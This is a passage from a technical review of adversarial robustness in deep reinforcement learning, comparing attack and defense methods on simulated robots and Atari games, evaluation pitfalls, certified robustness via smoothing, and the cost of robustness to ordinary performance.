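ATLA and PA-ATLA were the most robust PPO methods, the only ones whose returns stayed above 1,000 on all four tasks. PA-ATLA's lowest returns were between 10 and 33 percent below those reported in 2022, a modest decline for this field. VALT-SOFT did better still, with a lowest return on any task of 2,757, while every other method fell below 2,000 on at least one. This is strong evidence for VALT-SOFT, but it comes from the researchers who developed and tuned the method.

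### The 2026 evaluation and its cost

In September 2026, Andam and colleagues published tests of eight methods on three robots, with 2,328 attackers for each method and task. By their count, earlier papers had used between 30 and 216. Their attackers cover 776 combinations of settings, such as learning rates, with three random seeds for each. The last column shows how often each attack gave the lowest of the three returns across the 24 pairs of method and task.

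| Attack | Combinations of settings | Attackers | CPU-hours | Times strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS | 144 | 432 | 172 | 13 |
| SA-RL | 200 | 600 | 275 | 8 |
| PA-AD | 432 | 1,296 | 935 | 3 |

One complete sweep took about 1,382 CPU-hours, and all 24 took about 33,200. That total excludes training the agents and running the extra attacks used to select them. PA-AD took two thirds of the time but was rarely the strongest attack. RS, the oldest of the three attacks and the one that used the least compute, was the strongest in more than half of the cases. This may be partly because Ant, whose many coordinates suit PA-AD, was not included.

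On Walker2d, the lowest returns were 185 for WocaR-RL alone, 401 for the smoothness penalty alone and 4,444 for the two combined. "WocaR-RL alone" leaves out part of the original method, so its low return doesn't show that the original fails on its own. Liang and colleagues' WocaR-RL included its own smoothness penalty, whereas the loss that Andam and colleagues give for WocaR-RL contains only the worst-case value. Nakanishi and colleagues kept the original penalty, and their WocaR-PPO agent's return never fell below 3,791 on Walker2d.

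The figure of 185 therefore shows that a worst-case critic gives little protection without a smoothness penalty. It does not show that WocaR-RL failed as published, because the published method already included that penalty. Restoring it may account for much of the jump from 185 to 4,444.

Compared with using the penalty alone, adding the critic raised the lowest return by about 4,040 on Walker2d, 600 on HalfCheetah and 20 on Hopper. The gain on Walker2d may come more from the penalty's weight than from the critic. RaC-SA, which adjusts that weight during training and has no worst-case critic, reached a lowest return of 3,866 there. The agent with the penalty alone also had a much higher natural return than the combination (6,129 compared with 4,800), so its penalty may have been too weak.

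Andam and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which exaggerates these contrasts because it discards the highest and lowest quarters of the episodes. Suppose a robot earns 5,000 in 80 percent of episodes and falls at once in the rest. Its ordinary mean is 4,000, but its interquartile mean is 5,000, because all the falls are in the discarded lowest quarter. If it falls in 80 percent of episodes instead, its ordinary mean is 1,000, but its interquartile mean is close to zero.

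On Walker2d, RaC-Radial ranked first with 4,644, ahead of WocaR-RL with the penalty at 4,444. Under RS, however, RaC-Radial had an interquartile mean of 4,849 and a standard deviation of 2,002. A spread that large would be expected if the robot fell early in about one episode in five, which would put its ordinary mean near 3,800. WocaR-RL with the penalty may well be the safer agent, since its standard deviation was only 842 under RS and below 200 under the other two attacks.

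The largest gap in the evaluation is that Andam and colleagues trained every SA-RL and PA-AD attacker with PPO. WocaR-RL with the penalty scored 4,444, 4,470 and 4,466 on Walker2d under the three attacks. The smoothness-penalized agent of 2025 had looked just as consistent on the same task until eight SAC-trained attackers reduced its return to about 290. Dozens of the usual attackers had not exposed this weakness, so the evaluation's 2,328 attackers may also have missed something important.

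### Which agent a paper reports

Training the same method several times can produce very different agents, and researchers differ in which one they report. Nakanishi and colleagues report the median agent, which represents a typical run fairly but can hide frequent failures. On Ant, typically about two of the eight VALT-SOFT runs got stuck with a poor policy. When the attacker was present at every training step, three of eight got stuck, but the median agent was slightly more robust, with a lowest return of 2,908 compared with 2,757. A table of medians would therefore make the less reliable training method look better. Starting with a weak attacker and gradually strengthening it solved the problem and raised the median to 3,022.

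Andam and colleagues looked for each method's best agent. They trained agents with many settings and three random seeds, then kept those with high natural returns. They tested these against 40 RS attackers and discarded the agents that did badly. After running the full evaluation on the rest, they reported the one that did best.

This procedure uses the same kinds of attack to choose the agent and to judge it, which makes the result too favorable. Suppose ten agents are equally robust, but the search for attacks works better on some than on others, so their measured returns vary around 2,000 with a standard deviation of 500. The highest of the ten will be about 2,770 on average, and the extra 770 reflects luck in the search. All the methods in the study benefit, but those with more agents in the final round benefit more. This bias also makes the study's figures hard to compare with the medians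 of 2025.

A similar problem affects VALT. For each task, Nakanishi and colleagues chose the version, with or without the smoothness penalty, that had the higher lowest return in the final tests. This choice mattered a lot for VALT-EPS, which scored 3,442 on Walker2d without the penalty and 323 with it. It mattered less for VALT-SOFT. Using the penalty on every task would have reduced VALT-SOFT's lowest return on Walker2d from 4,981 to 2,838 and left its other results unchanged, so the claim that it is robust on all four tasks still holds against this objection.

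### RoAd-RL

Some of these problems arise because each research group writes its own test code. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) introduces an open-source library that tests any combination of agent, attack and defense in the same way. The library fixes random seeds and records results in standard files, so other researchers can repeat a test exactly.

The first benchmark used DQN, PPO and SAC agents on two tasks: landing a spacecraft, with 8 observed coordinates, and driving on a highway, with 25. It combined the six agents, one per algorithm and task, with three attacks (FGSM, PGD and JSMA, which changes only the most influential coordinates) and several defenses that clean up the observation before the agent sees it. Including tests without an attack or defense, there were 192 combinations and 115,200 episodes.

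The score is the area under the curve of return against budget, from ε = 0 to 0.05, divided by the same area without an attack. A score of 1 means the attack did no harm on average. An agent can still score well if its return collapses at larger budgets. For example, one that plays perfectly up to ε = 0.025 and earns nothing at 0.05 scores about 0.75.

A defense can lower an agent's score more than the attack does. In the landing task, FGSM reduced the DQN agent's score to 0.79, and adding a detector that replaces suspicious observations reduced it further, to about −2.0. Averaging the last three observations raised the SAC agent's score under PGD from 0.59 to 0.75. Mohan and colleagues conclude that this kind of smoothing "consistently achieves strong performance", but their results contradict this. In the highway task, smoothing cut the SAC agent's score from about 1.00 to 0.54, although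 the attacks had barely affected that agent.

Some of the high scores probably do not reflect robustness. The PPO highway agent scored 1.000 under every attack and with every defense, including defenses that ruined other agents. An agent that ignores its observations would get the same scores. The PPO landing agent scored above 1 under attack because it performed poorly even without an attack, as Mohan and colleagues acknowledge.

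The attacks are also weak. PGD did less damage than single-step FGSM to the DQN agent in the landing task (0.85 compared with 0.79). By default, each of PGD's ten steps is a tenth of the budget, so a coordinate that starts at its true value reaches the limit only if every step moves it in the same direction. The attacks compute their gradients for the agent without its defense, although a real attacker might know about the defense and target both. For SAC, the budget limits the ℓ2 norm, which gives the attacker much less room than the ℓ∞ limit used for DQN and PPO.

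The benchmark includes no learned attackers and no adversarially trained agents, so it can't show which of ATLA, WocaR-RL and VALT is most robust. Mohan and colleagues plan to add adversarial training and black-box attacks. The library would be more useful for this comparison if it also included RS and the learned attacks.

### Which claims survived

The 2026 tests support the claim that a smoothness penalty strengthens other defenses, since adding it raised the lowest return of both RADIAL and WocaR-RL on all three robots. The penalty was not enough by itself for PPO on Walker2d, where the two re-evaluations measured returns of 281 and 401, compared with 2,076 in 2020. It may still be enough with another algorithm. A SAC agent with the penalty kept a return of 5,180 on Walker2d in 2025, even under SAC-trained attackers.

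Training against a learned attacker also works, but only under some conditions. The ATLA agents of 2025 had memory, trained for a long time, and on most tasks used a smoothness penalty. The ATLA agent in the Advis tests had none of these, and its return on Walker2d fell to 222 under attack. The original figures for ATLA on Ant and for SA-PPO on several tasks were far too high.

No ranking of the methods has held across evaluations. WocaR-PPO led on all four robots in 2022, but when PPO methods were compared in 2025, it led only on Walker2d. ATLA led on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and the smoothness penalty led on Ant.

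Claims about Atari games have had less scrutiny, because both re-evaluations tested only robot tasks. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Korkmaz, which found that the robust agents of Zhang and colleagues and of Oikarinen and colleagues were still vulnerable to changes that do not depend on the agent's policy. The nearly perfect Atari scores at ε = 1/255 need to be tested against as many learned attackers as the robot agents have faced.

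### A test that could settle the rest

For a decisive comparison, researchers would give every method the same memory and training budget, and publish the trained agents so that others could attack them. They would test the agents with RS, gradient attacks on the agent's critic, and SA-RL and PA-AD attackers trained with both PPO and SAC. If an agent has memory, some attackers should be able to see it. Researchers would choose the settings with one group of attackers and judge the agents with another. They would report all training runs, the ordinary mean and the share of episodes that end in an early fall. They would also plot the lowest return against the number of attackers tried, because a curve that is still falling at the end means the search stopped too soon.

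Running the 2026 sweep on eight training runs of eight methods on four robots would take about 354,000 CPU-hours, even without SAC attackers. Researchers could avoid much of this by not testing agents that have already failed. In the 2026 evaluation, six of the 24 agents had a lowest return below 1,000, and RS alone pushed all six below that level using an eighth of the total compute. Researchers could therefore start with RS and run the more compute-intensive attacks only on the agents that pass. But an agent that passes RS may still be vulnerable. RS left the smoothness-penalized agent on Walker2d with a return of 4,097, and only the SAC-trained attackers exposed its weakness.

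## Whether robustness can be proved instead of tested

Tests give only an upper limit on an agent's return under the optimal attacker. A certificate gives a lower limit. It is a mathematical guarantee that holds for every attack within the budget, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Together, the two kinds of evidence enclose the true figure:

$$\text{certified return}\ \le\ \text{return under the optimal attacker}\ \le\ \text{worst measured return}$$

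If the outer two figures are close, researchers know almost exactly how robust the agent is. So far they have been close in only a few games, mainly because certifying a whole episode is much harder than certifying one action.

### Certified actions

For a DQN, the simplest guarantee is that no allowed perturbation changes the agent's action. Let a\* be the action it prefers on the true frame. Convex relaxation, which some methods also use in training, gives an upper limit on how much each other action's Q-value could exceed that of a\* on any observation in B(s). If this limit is zero or less for every other action, a\* is certified. If a limit is slightly above zero, a\* may still be safe, because the relaxation is loose.

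Zhang and colleagues measured the share of certified actions in their 2020 Atari tests at ε = 1/255. The table compares the two versions of SA-DQN, which differ in how they estimate the smoothness penalty during training.

| Game | Gradient search: certified actions | Gradient search: return under PGD | Convex relaxation: certified actions | Convex relaxation: return under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
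| Pong | 0% | 21 | 100% | 21 |
| Freeway | 0% | 23.7 | 100% | 30 |
| BankHeist | 0% | 1,006 | 98.4% | 1,232 |
| RoadRunner | 0% | 20,402 | 47.5% | 44,732 |

The agent trained with gradient search won every point in Pong under PGD, yet none of its actions were certified. This doesn't prove that a successful attack exists, because training with gradient search does nothing to keep the relaxation's bounds tight, and they may be too loose to certify even a safe action. In RoadRunner, PGD didn't harm the agent trained with convex relaxation, but more than half of its actions had no certificate. Oikarinen and colleagues' greedy worst-case test gave an SA-DQN agent a score of zero in that game, but the test also relies on convex relaxation, so its result doesn't show whether PGD missed an attack.

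A robot's torques nearly always change a little when its observation changes, so no one can certify that they stay the same. Zhang and colleagues instead computed an upper limit on the size of the change. This limit was a few times smaller for SA-DDPG than for the other DDPG agents on all five tasks.

### Why certified actions do not add up to a certified return

If every action in an episode is certified, an attacker cannot alter the episode, and its return is certified too. A single uncertified action breaks this guarantee, because an attacker might change that action, which could take the game into states the original episode never visited, where nobody has checked the agent's actions.

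To restore the guarantee, a program would have to play out every possible sequence of actions. With n uncertified steps and m possible actions at each, there are $m^n$ episodes to check. (Zhang and colleagues print $n^m$, which must be a slip.) At BankHeist's rate of uncertified steps, an episode of 1,000 steps would have about 16 of them, and two possible actions at each would give 65,536 episodes. At RoadRunner's rate, the same calculation gives a 159-digit number. Both figures could be too low, since the new episodes could contain more uncertified steps than the original.

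Even a certification rate of 100 percent covers only the episodes that Zhang and colleagues ran. Pong starts from random conditions, and they could not check every one. For a robot, a proof would also require calculating how every torque within the certified range affects the reward and the next state. They considered this feasible only for very simple tasks, such as balancing an inverted pendulum. The general bound on the lost return avoids these calculations but is too loose to help at γ = 0.99.

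### Certifying the whole episode with noise

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) certifies the return directly and allows individual actions to change. It adapts randomized smoothing by adding fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the agent's observation at every step. The agent acts on this single noisy observation, so it chooses actions about as fast as it would without the noise.

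The noise partly hides the attack. If an attacker shifts an observation by much less than σ, the agent sees noisy observations that could easily have occurred without an attack. The guarantee uses a single budget for the whole episode, where $p_t$ is the perturbation at step t:

$$\sqrt{\sum_t\|p_t\|_2^2}\ \le\ B$$

The attacker can spread this budget evenly or save it for the moments that matter. Suppose the noisy agent reaches a certain return with probability at least p when nobody attacks. Under any attack within the budget, it still does so with probability at least:

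$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big)$$

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function. An agent that wins 95 percent of its rounds without an attack is guaranteed to win at least 74 percent on average under attack when B = σ, and at least 36 percent when B = 2σ. For games with many possible scores, applying the formula to every score gives a lower bound on the expected return.

The difficult part of the proof concerns an attacker who adapts during the episode. The agent's actions reveal something about the noise it has drawn, and the attacker can use this to choose the next perturbation. The combined observations then no longer follow a simple shifted Gaussian distribution, which the certificates for image classifiers require. Kumar and colleagues solved the problem in three steps:

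1. They showed that the attacker gains nothing from randomness, because at least one fixed set of choices does as much harm as the random strategy.
2. They used the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, to find the hardest case: among all games that the agent wins with probability p without an attack, the one it wins least often under attack.
3. In that hardest case, only the length of a perturbation matters, and not its direction. Starting from the last step, they could therefore move the budget backward until all of it fell on one coordinate of the first observation, without changing the probability of winning.

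This leaves a single Gaussian shifted by B, which gives the formula. The bound is tight in general, because Kumar and colleagues constructed a one-step game that meets it exactly. Any improvement therefore has to use knowledge about the particular game.

### What policy smoothing certified

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, a single round of Pong, 250 steps of Freeway, and Mountain Car, in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill. They trained the agents with noise and estimated each certificate from 10,000 episodes, at 95 percent confidence. In CartPole and Pong, the smoothed agents' certified return was higher than the measured return of ordinary agents under attack, so the certificate guarantees an improvement on these two tasks.

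It failed on a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has 21 points. The formula covers a worst case in which one perturbation can decide all later rewards, but in Pong a lost point has little effect on the next one. An attacker needs a total budget of 5σ to apply a perturbation of length σ in each of 25 rounds, but the formula must allow for all 5σ falling on one decision that settles the whole game.

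The number of test episodes also limits the guarantee. Even if the agent succeeds in all 10,000, the researchers can be 95 percent confident only that p is at least 0.9997, so the guaranteed probability drops below one half once B exceeds about 3.4σ.

### CROP

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, used smoothing to certify both actions and returns. Their attacker may perturb every observation by up to ε in the ℓ2 norm. For single actions, the agent averages its Q-values over many noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. If the two best actions have averages $\tilde Q_1$ and $\tilde Q_2$, and all Q-values lie between $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$, the action cannot change for any perturbation shorter than:

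$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tilde Q_1-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right)-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tilde Q_2-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right)\right]$$

More noise increases the factor in front but usually brings the two averages closer together, so the best σ depends on the game. Among nine training methods, RADIAL had the largest certified radii in Freeway at every noise level up to σ = 1. In Pong, SA-DQN with convex relaxation did best, and most agents needed σ between 0.01 and 0.03. The radii in Pong rose and fell periodically during play.

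Wu and colleagues offered three guarantees for the return over an episode of H steps:

- **Expected return:** The certified loss is at most $0.8\,\epsilon\sqrt H/\sigma$ times the range of possible returns. When $\epsilon\sqrt H=\sigma$, this allows a loss of 80 percent of the range. Kumar and colleagues' formula limits the loss to 38 percent for the same total budget.
- **Percentiles:** The p-th percentile under attack is at least as high as a lower percentile without one, given by $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\epsilon\sqrt H/\sigma)$. When $\epsilon\sqrt H=\sigma$, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the returns without an attack.
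- **Absolute minimum:** A search follows every action that the certified radii cannot rule out and takes the lowest return it finds. It starts with ε = 0 and raises ε each time to the next value at which another action becomes possible.

The derivation of the first two guarantees assumes a fixed sequence of perturbations. However, the percentile guarantee also follows from Kumar and colleagues' theorem with $B=\epsilon\sqrt H$, so it holds against attackers who adapt.

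The absolute minimum is the most informative of the three, but it requires a deterministic game and a search tree that stays small. Determinism also makes the problem too easy. Kumar and colleagues point out that an agent in a deterministic Atari game could memorize a winning sequence of actions and ignore its observations, so they used a version that randomly repeats the agent's actions.

### Certificates for cautious objectives

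An expected return can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, therefore certified an exponential utility of the return X:

$$U_\beta(X)=\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta X}\big],\qquad \beta<0$$

Suppose an agent earns 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. Its expected return is 5, but its utility at β = −0.2 is only 2.8. An agent that always earns 5 has a utility of 5. The utility is never higher than the expected return, so a lower bound on the utility is also a lower bound on the expected return.

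The method extends *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which finds a lower bound on the average return directly by optimization. It replaces the set of distributions over episodes that an attacker could cause with a larger set that is easier to search, which contains every distribution within a certain divergence of the unattacked one. Finding the worst case in this larger set is a convex problem with two unknowns. Because the bound relies on sampled episodes, it holds with 99 percent confidence.

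Li and colleagues assume that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. This seems harmless for the ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets they tested, since Kumar and colleagues' theorem gives the same limits for attacks spread over the whole episode. For ℓp norms with p > 2, an attacker can gain by spreading the perturbation, so the assumption would matter. The method doesn't cover the ℓ∞ norm. The published pseudocode applies the exponential after every reward instead of once per episode. If the experiments did the same, they computed a different quantity.

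In tests on Lunar Lander, CartPole and a machine-maintenance problem, agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds than ordinary agents, especially at large budgets. The bounds first rose and then fell as training became more cautious. The maintenance problem suggests why. A cautious agent repairs the machine earlier, so it is less likely to miss a necessary repair because of a false reading, but an overly cautious agent spends too much on repairs.

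Li and colleagues did not attack their agents, so nobody knows how tight these bounds are. The bounds are probably informative only for small budgets. In Lunar Lander, the noise was 0.05 and the budgets ranged up to 1. At an ℓ1 budget of 0.2, the relaxed problem already lets the attacker change the outcome of 95 percent of episodes.

### The gap between certified and measured returns

In Pong, all the actions of the SA-DQN agent trained with convex relaxation were certified in the test episodes, so its certified return in those episodes is 21, the same as its return under PGD. In Freeway, both returns are 30, unless the certification rate was rounded up to 100 percent and a few steps were uncertified. For BankHeist and RoadRunner, the action certificates don't give a certified return.

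For agents with high certified robustness, CROP's absolute lower bound on the return exactly matched the return under PGD over a wide range of perturbation budgets. Its bound on the expected return was much looser. Some agents had the same return under PGD but very different certified returns, so the attack alone could not distinguish them.

Agents that used policy smoothing withstood attacks far better than their certificates guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificate was loose or the attack was weak. Smoothed agents are hard to attack because the attacker can plan for the average effect of the noise added to the agent's observations but cannot predict the next draw.

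### Whether the guarantees are large enough

The case for certificates is strongest where tests have been most misleading. The smoothness-penalized Walker2d agent, for example, looked robust until it faced SAC-trained attackers, and a valid certificate rules out that kind of surprise. Certification can also take less computing time than testing. At the speed Kumar and colleagues report for low noise, 10,000 rounds of Pong take about 1.3 hours on one graphics card, while the 2026 sweep of learned attacks took 1,382 CPU-hours for each robot agent.

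The main weakness of smoothing certificates is that they cover only small attacks. The standard Atari attack changes every pixel of an 84 × 84 frame by one gray level, which has an ℓ2 length of 0.33. Over the roughly 100 steps of one Pong round, the combined length is 3.3. To guarantee even a 50 percent chance of winning against this attack, the standard deviation σ of the smoothing noise would have to be about 1, the entire range from black to white.

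CROP's action certificates have the same problem in Pong. At σ = 0.03, an action has a certified radius of only 0.04 even when its average Q-value is at 90 percent of the range and the runner-up's is at 10 percent. That radius covers a change of about ten gray levels in a single pixel, but not a change of one gray level in every pixel. Convex relaxation covers the standard attack, but only for networks trained to keep its bounds tight. In Freeway, the certified agent scored 30 without an attack, compared with 34 for an ordinary agent.

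Kumar, Wu, Li and their colleagues did not test their certificates on the walking and running robots used to benchmark most defenses. On a 17-coordinate robot such as Walker2d, the usual budget of 0.05 adds up to an ℓ2 length of 6.5 over 1,000 steps. Policy smoothing would need noise of almost two standard deviations in every coordinate to give a guarantee of 50 percent, and a robot that has to balance is unlikely to walk with so much noise in its readings. The disputes over ATLA, WocaR-RL and the smoothness penalty on these robots therefore still depend on tests.

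## Whether robustness must cost ordinary performance

A deployed agent may face no attacker most of the time, so its natural return matters at least as much as its return under attack. Researchers disagree about whether making an agent robust has to lower its natural return.

One view is that a policy made robust to attack must perform worse when there is no attack. Suppose a robot can take a short route along a ledge or a longer one over open ground. The short route has a return of 100 without an attack but only 20 under the optimal attack, because a false position reading can send the robot over the edge. The long route has a return of 90 without an attack and 70 under the optimal one. An attack can begin at any moment, so the robot can't wait for one before choosing the long route. If it must get at least 70 under attack, it has to take the long route and accept a return 10 lower when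 there is no attack. Two other examples suggest the same conflict. In the three-state example, no memoryless policy is best from every starting state, and in the grid example, the agent's worst-case rule made it wander when there was no attacker.

The opposing view is that small perturbations rarely change which action is right, so one policy can be both optimal and robust. Li and colleagues developed a theory of this in 2024 and extended it in 2025.

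### Perturbations that leave the best action unchanged

Let Q\* be the Q-function of the best policy in the ordinary MDP. The intrinsic SA-MDP allows the attacker to show only observations that have the same best action as the true state:

$$B^*(s)=\Big\{\hat s\in B(s):\ \arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s,a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\Big\}$$

If "up" is best in the true state, the attacker may show any nearby state in which "up" is also best, but none in which "down" is best.

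Li and colleagues prove that in this model the ordinary optimal policy π\*, which is deterministic and memoryless, is always best in every state under the optimal attacker. The attack never changes the action that π\* takes, so π\* earns the same return as it would without an attack. Any other policy under attack behaves like some ordinary policy, and no ordinary policy earns more than π\*.

Li and colleagues also argue that B\*(s) rarely differs from B(s). The two differ only at states within ε of a state where two actions tie for best, or of a point where Q\* jumps and the best action changes. They consider such states rare in complex tasks and conclude that the intrinsic model applies wherever the SA-MDP does.

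### How much the definition assumes

The robust policy exists almost by definition, because the model excludes every attack that could mislead π\*. In the three-state example, the attacker could no longer show the agent S2 when it is in S1, so the difficulty would disappear. The theory therefore depends on the claim that the excluded attacks are rare.

That claim is doubtful. If Q\* is continuous, an agent moving smoothly from a region where "left" is best to one where "right" is best must cross a tie. In d dimensions, these ties normally form a surface with d − 1 dimensions. Li and colleagues estimate that the affected states fill a volume of about $\epsilon^d$, but their proof covers only a finite number of tied states. The volume around a surface shrinks only in proportion to ε.

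In a 17-dimensional unit cube with ε = 0.05, a single tied point affects at most $0.1^{17}$ of the volume, a flat boundary across one coordinate affects a tenth, and a boundary that depends equally on all 17 coordinates affects about half. An agent may also spend much of its time near a boundary. In the pendulum task, for example, the best torque reverses around the position where the pendulum should stay.

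For robots, the definition is too strict to be useful. The proofs assume a finite list of actions, but a robot's best torque normally changes a little whenever the state does. Hardly any false observation would have exactly the same best torque as the true state, so the definition would allow the attacker almost no false observations.

The grid experiments with belief-based agents are a direct counterexample, since the ordinary Q-learning agent did well only when nobody attacked it. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* points out that even a greedy policy based on an accurate Q\* can be exploited this way.

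A weaker claim is easier to defend. Near a tie, the wrong action costs little because the two actions have nearly the same value. Suppose that changing the state by an allowed perturbation never changes Q\* by more than Δ. The best action for the false observation is then at most 2Δ worse than the best action for the true state. Summed over time, the loss is at most:

$$V^*(s)-\tilde V^{\pi^*}(s)\ \le\ \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

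This bound covers every attack in B(s) and applies to continuous torques. When values change slowly, it guarantees that the ordinary optimum is nearly robust. But at γ = 0.99 it multiplies Δ by 200, and on a ledge Δ can be most of the return. Li and colleagues expect robot tasks to have continuous values because physical laws are smooth, but an episode of Hopper ends abruptly when the torso tilts too far.

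The theory fits Atari at ε = 1/255 much better, because two real frames are rarely that similar.

### Errors that an average hides

If the ordinary optimal policy is robust in Atari games, a DQN trained to approximate it should be robust too. Li and colleagues attribute DQN's lack of robustness to how training measures error. DQN reduces the average error over the states it visits, and that average can be small even when errors are large in narrow gaps between those states.

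Suppose the states are the points on a line from 0 to 1, and the attacker can shift each observation by up to ε = 0.01. A Q-function ranks the best action first except in 50 evenly spaced intervals, each 0.00002 wide. Without an attack, the agent makes mistakes in 0.1 percent of states. But every state is within 0.01 of one of these intervals, so the attacker can always cause a mistake. Limiting the Q-function's largest error over all states, the infinity norm of the error, rules out such intervals wherever the best action's value is clearly higher than the others.

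The true error can't be measured because Q\* is unknown, but the Bellman error can. It is the difference between Q and the update target $\mathcal TQ$, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The largest Bellman error limits the largest true error:

$$\|Q-Q^*\|_\infty\ \le\ \frac{\|\mathcal TQ-Q\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

Their method, CAR-DQN, approximates this goal. For each stored step i, it finds the observation near the true state where the prediction is furthest from the target:

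$$e_i=\max_{\hat s\in B(s_i)}\Big|r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_i',a')-Q(\hat s,a_i)\Big|,\qquad L=\sum_i w_ie_i,\quad w_i\propto e^{e_i/\lambda}$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 over the batch. A small λ concentrates training on the step with the largest error, while an infinite λ gives every step equal weight.

With convex relaxation, CAR-DQN lost almost no performance on unperturbed observations. It scored 33.2 in Freeway, 1,350 in BankHeist and 49,398 in RoadRunner, compared with 33.9, 1,317 and 41,492 for an ordinary DQN. PGD attacks at 1/255 barely changed its scores. The gain in RoadRunner may partly come from longer training, since CAR-DQN started from a trained DQN and continued for another 4.5 million steps. The tests did not include learned attackers.

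The experiments give less support to the infinity norm itself. In RoadRunner under PGD, the agent scored 48,230 with λ = 1, 36,760 with equal weights, and 24,540 when it trained only on the state with the largest error in the batch. An ordinary DQN scored 0, so most of the protection seems to come from checking the observations around each visited state. Training only on the worst state also lowered the score without an attack (25,160 compared with 49,500).

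### The measured costs

The effect of state-adversarial training on robots' ordinary performance varies widely. In the 2021 tests by Zhang and colleagues, SA-PPO reduced the natural return by 49 percent on HalfCheetah (from 7,117 to 3,632) and by 25 percent on Ant. It barely changed the return on Walker2d and raised it on Hopper, as it had on Humanoid in 2020.

The apparent loss in ordinary performance also depends on which ordinary agent is used for comparison. On HalfCheetah, CAR-PPO, the robot version of CAR-DQN, had a natural return of 5,053, and ordinary PPO scored 5,048 in the same tests. CAR-PPO's return was 29 percent lower than that of the ordinary agent from 2021.

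*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports a loss of ordinary performance that looks more like a result of caution. Some simulated cars drove more slowly than an ordinary agent, which lowered their natural return from 853 to between 721 and 794, but they incurred no safety cost at attack budgets up to 0.10. In a drone task, agents with a smoothness penalty were safer under attack, but their natural return was 553 instead of 1,137.

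Li and colleagues reported the largest losses in a December 2025 study. Their method, ARPO, trains PPO directly to maximize its return under the strongest attacker they could find. It lowered the natural return by 32 percent on Hopper, 56 percent on Walker2d, 72 percent on HalfCheetah and 68 percent on Ant.

### Poor stationary points and BARPO

Li and colleagues attribute these losses to the way training searches for a good policy. PPO improves a policy in small steps and can stop at a stationary point, where no small change helps. The strongest attacker creates more of these points because it sharply lowers the return of any fragile policy, including policies that the agent would have to pass through to reach a better one.

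Suppose a robot that walks slowly can learn a fast run only by first learning an unsteady jog. Without an attack, the walk earns a reward of 1,400, the jog 2,500 and the run 5,000, so training moves from one to the next. Under the strongest attack, the walk earns 1,100, the jog 300 and the run 4,500. The run is still best, but a robot trained under this attack stops at the walk because every small change toward the jog lowers its reward.

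Li and colleagues found that about a third of the starting policies led to a poor stationary point in a problem with two states and two actions. This shows that training can end at such a point, but not that this caused the performance losses on robots, whose policies have thousands of parameters.

Their remedy, BARPO, gives the attacker a less destructive goal. The attacker shows the agent the observation that most changes its action distribution, measured by KL divergence, instead of the one that most lowers its return. SA-PPO penalizes this change, while BARPO trains the agent to earn a high return despite it. The full method also includes the ordinary PPO objective.

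The table shows the two changes separately. Each cell gives the natural return, then the lowest return under six attacks, for the median of 17 agents.

| Task | PPO | ARPO | ARPO with ordinary objective | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,699 / 1,130 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,997 / about 1,090 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
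| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | about 5,400 / 1,185 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Adding the ordinary objective to ARPO restored nearly all of the natural return, and the return under attack fell only on Ant. Changing the attacker's goal then mainly improved the return under attack, especially on HalfCheetah and Ant. Recovering natural return therefore doesn't require a weaker attacker, although one also helps, since BARPO without the ordinary objective roughly doubled ARPO's natural return on Walker2d and Ant.

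Ordinary performance and robustness still conflicted somewhat on Walker2d, where adding the ordinary objective to BARPO raised the natural return from about 4,270 to 4,732 but lowered the return under attack from about 3,470 to 2,699.

BARPO's lead over earlier methods is less certain. Its main comparison left out CAR-PPO, although CAR-PPO's 2025 results were better under attack on all four tasks, including 4,303 on Walker2d and 4,860 on HalfCheetah. CAR-PPO was sensitive to λ, and changing it from 100 to 10 cut the lowest return on Walker2d from 4,303 to 1,098. Both methods need testing against more attackers, because Andam and colleagues found that the attacker settings that do the most damage to one agent often fail against another.

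### Attacks that leave some reward within reach

BARPO changes the attacker's goal. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* instead limits the attacker's strength in each situation so that a share α of the gap between natural and worst-case value remains achievable.

The choice of α determines how much natural return the agent will give up for safety. Approximately, it switches to a safer action when:

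$$\text{gain in worst-case value}\ >\ \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\text{loss in natural value}$$

In the ledge example, the long route gains 50 points in the worst case and loses 10 without an attack. At α = 0.6, the worst-case gain only has to exceed 15 to outweigh that loss, so the agent takes the long route. At α = 0.9, it would have to exceed 90, so the agent stays on the ledge.

A gridworld example shows why some limit can help. The attacker could change the agent's movements, and certain cells ended the game with a penalty. An agent that planned for the worst case avoided the path to the goal, while one that planned with α = 0.3 reached the goal.

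For larger problems, the method keeps the direction of an ordinary gradient attack and adjusts only its size:

1. A learned critic estimates the return that a slowly updated copy of the agent would earn after perturbations of different sizes.
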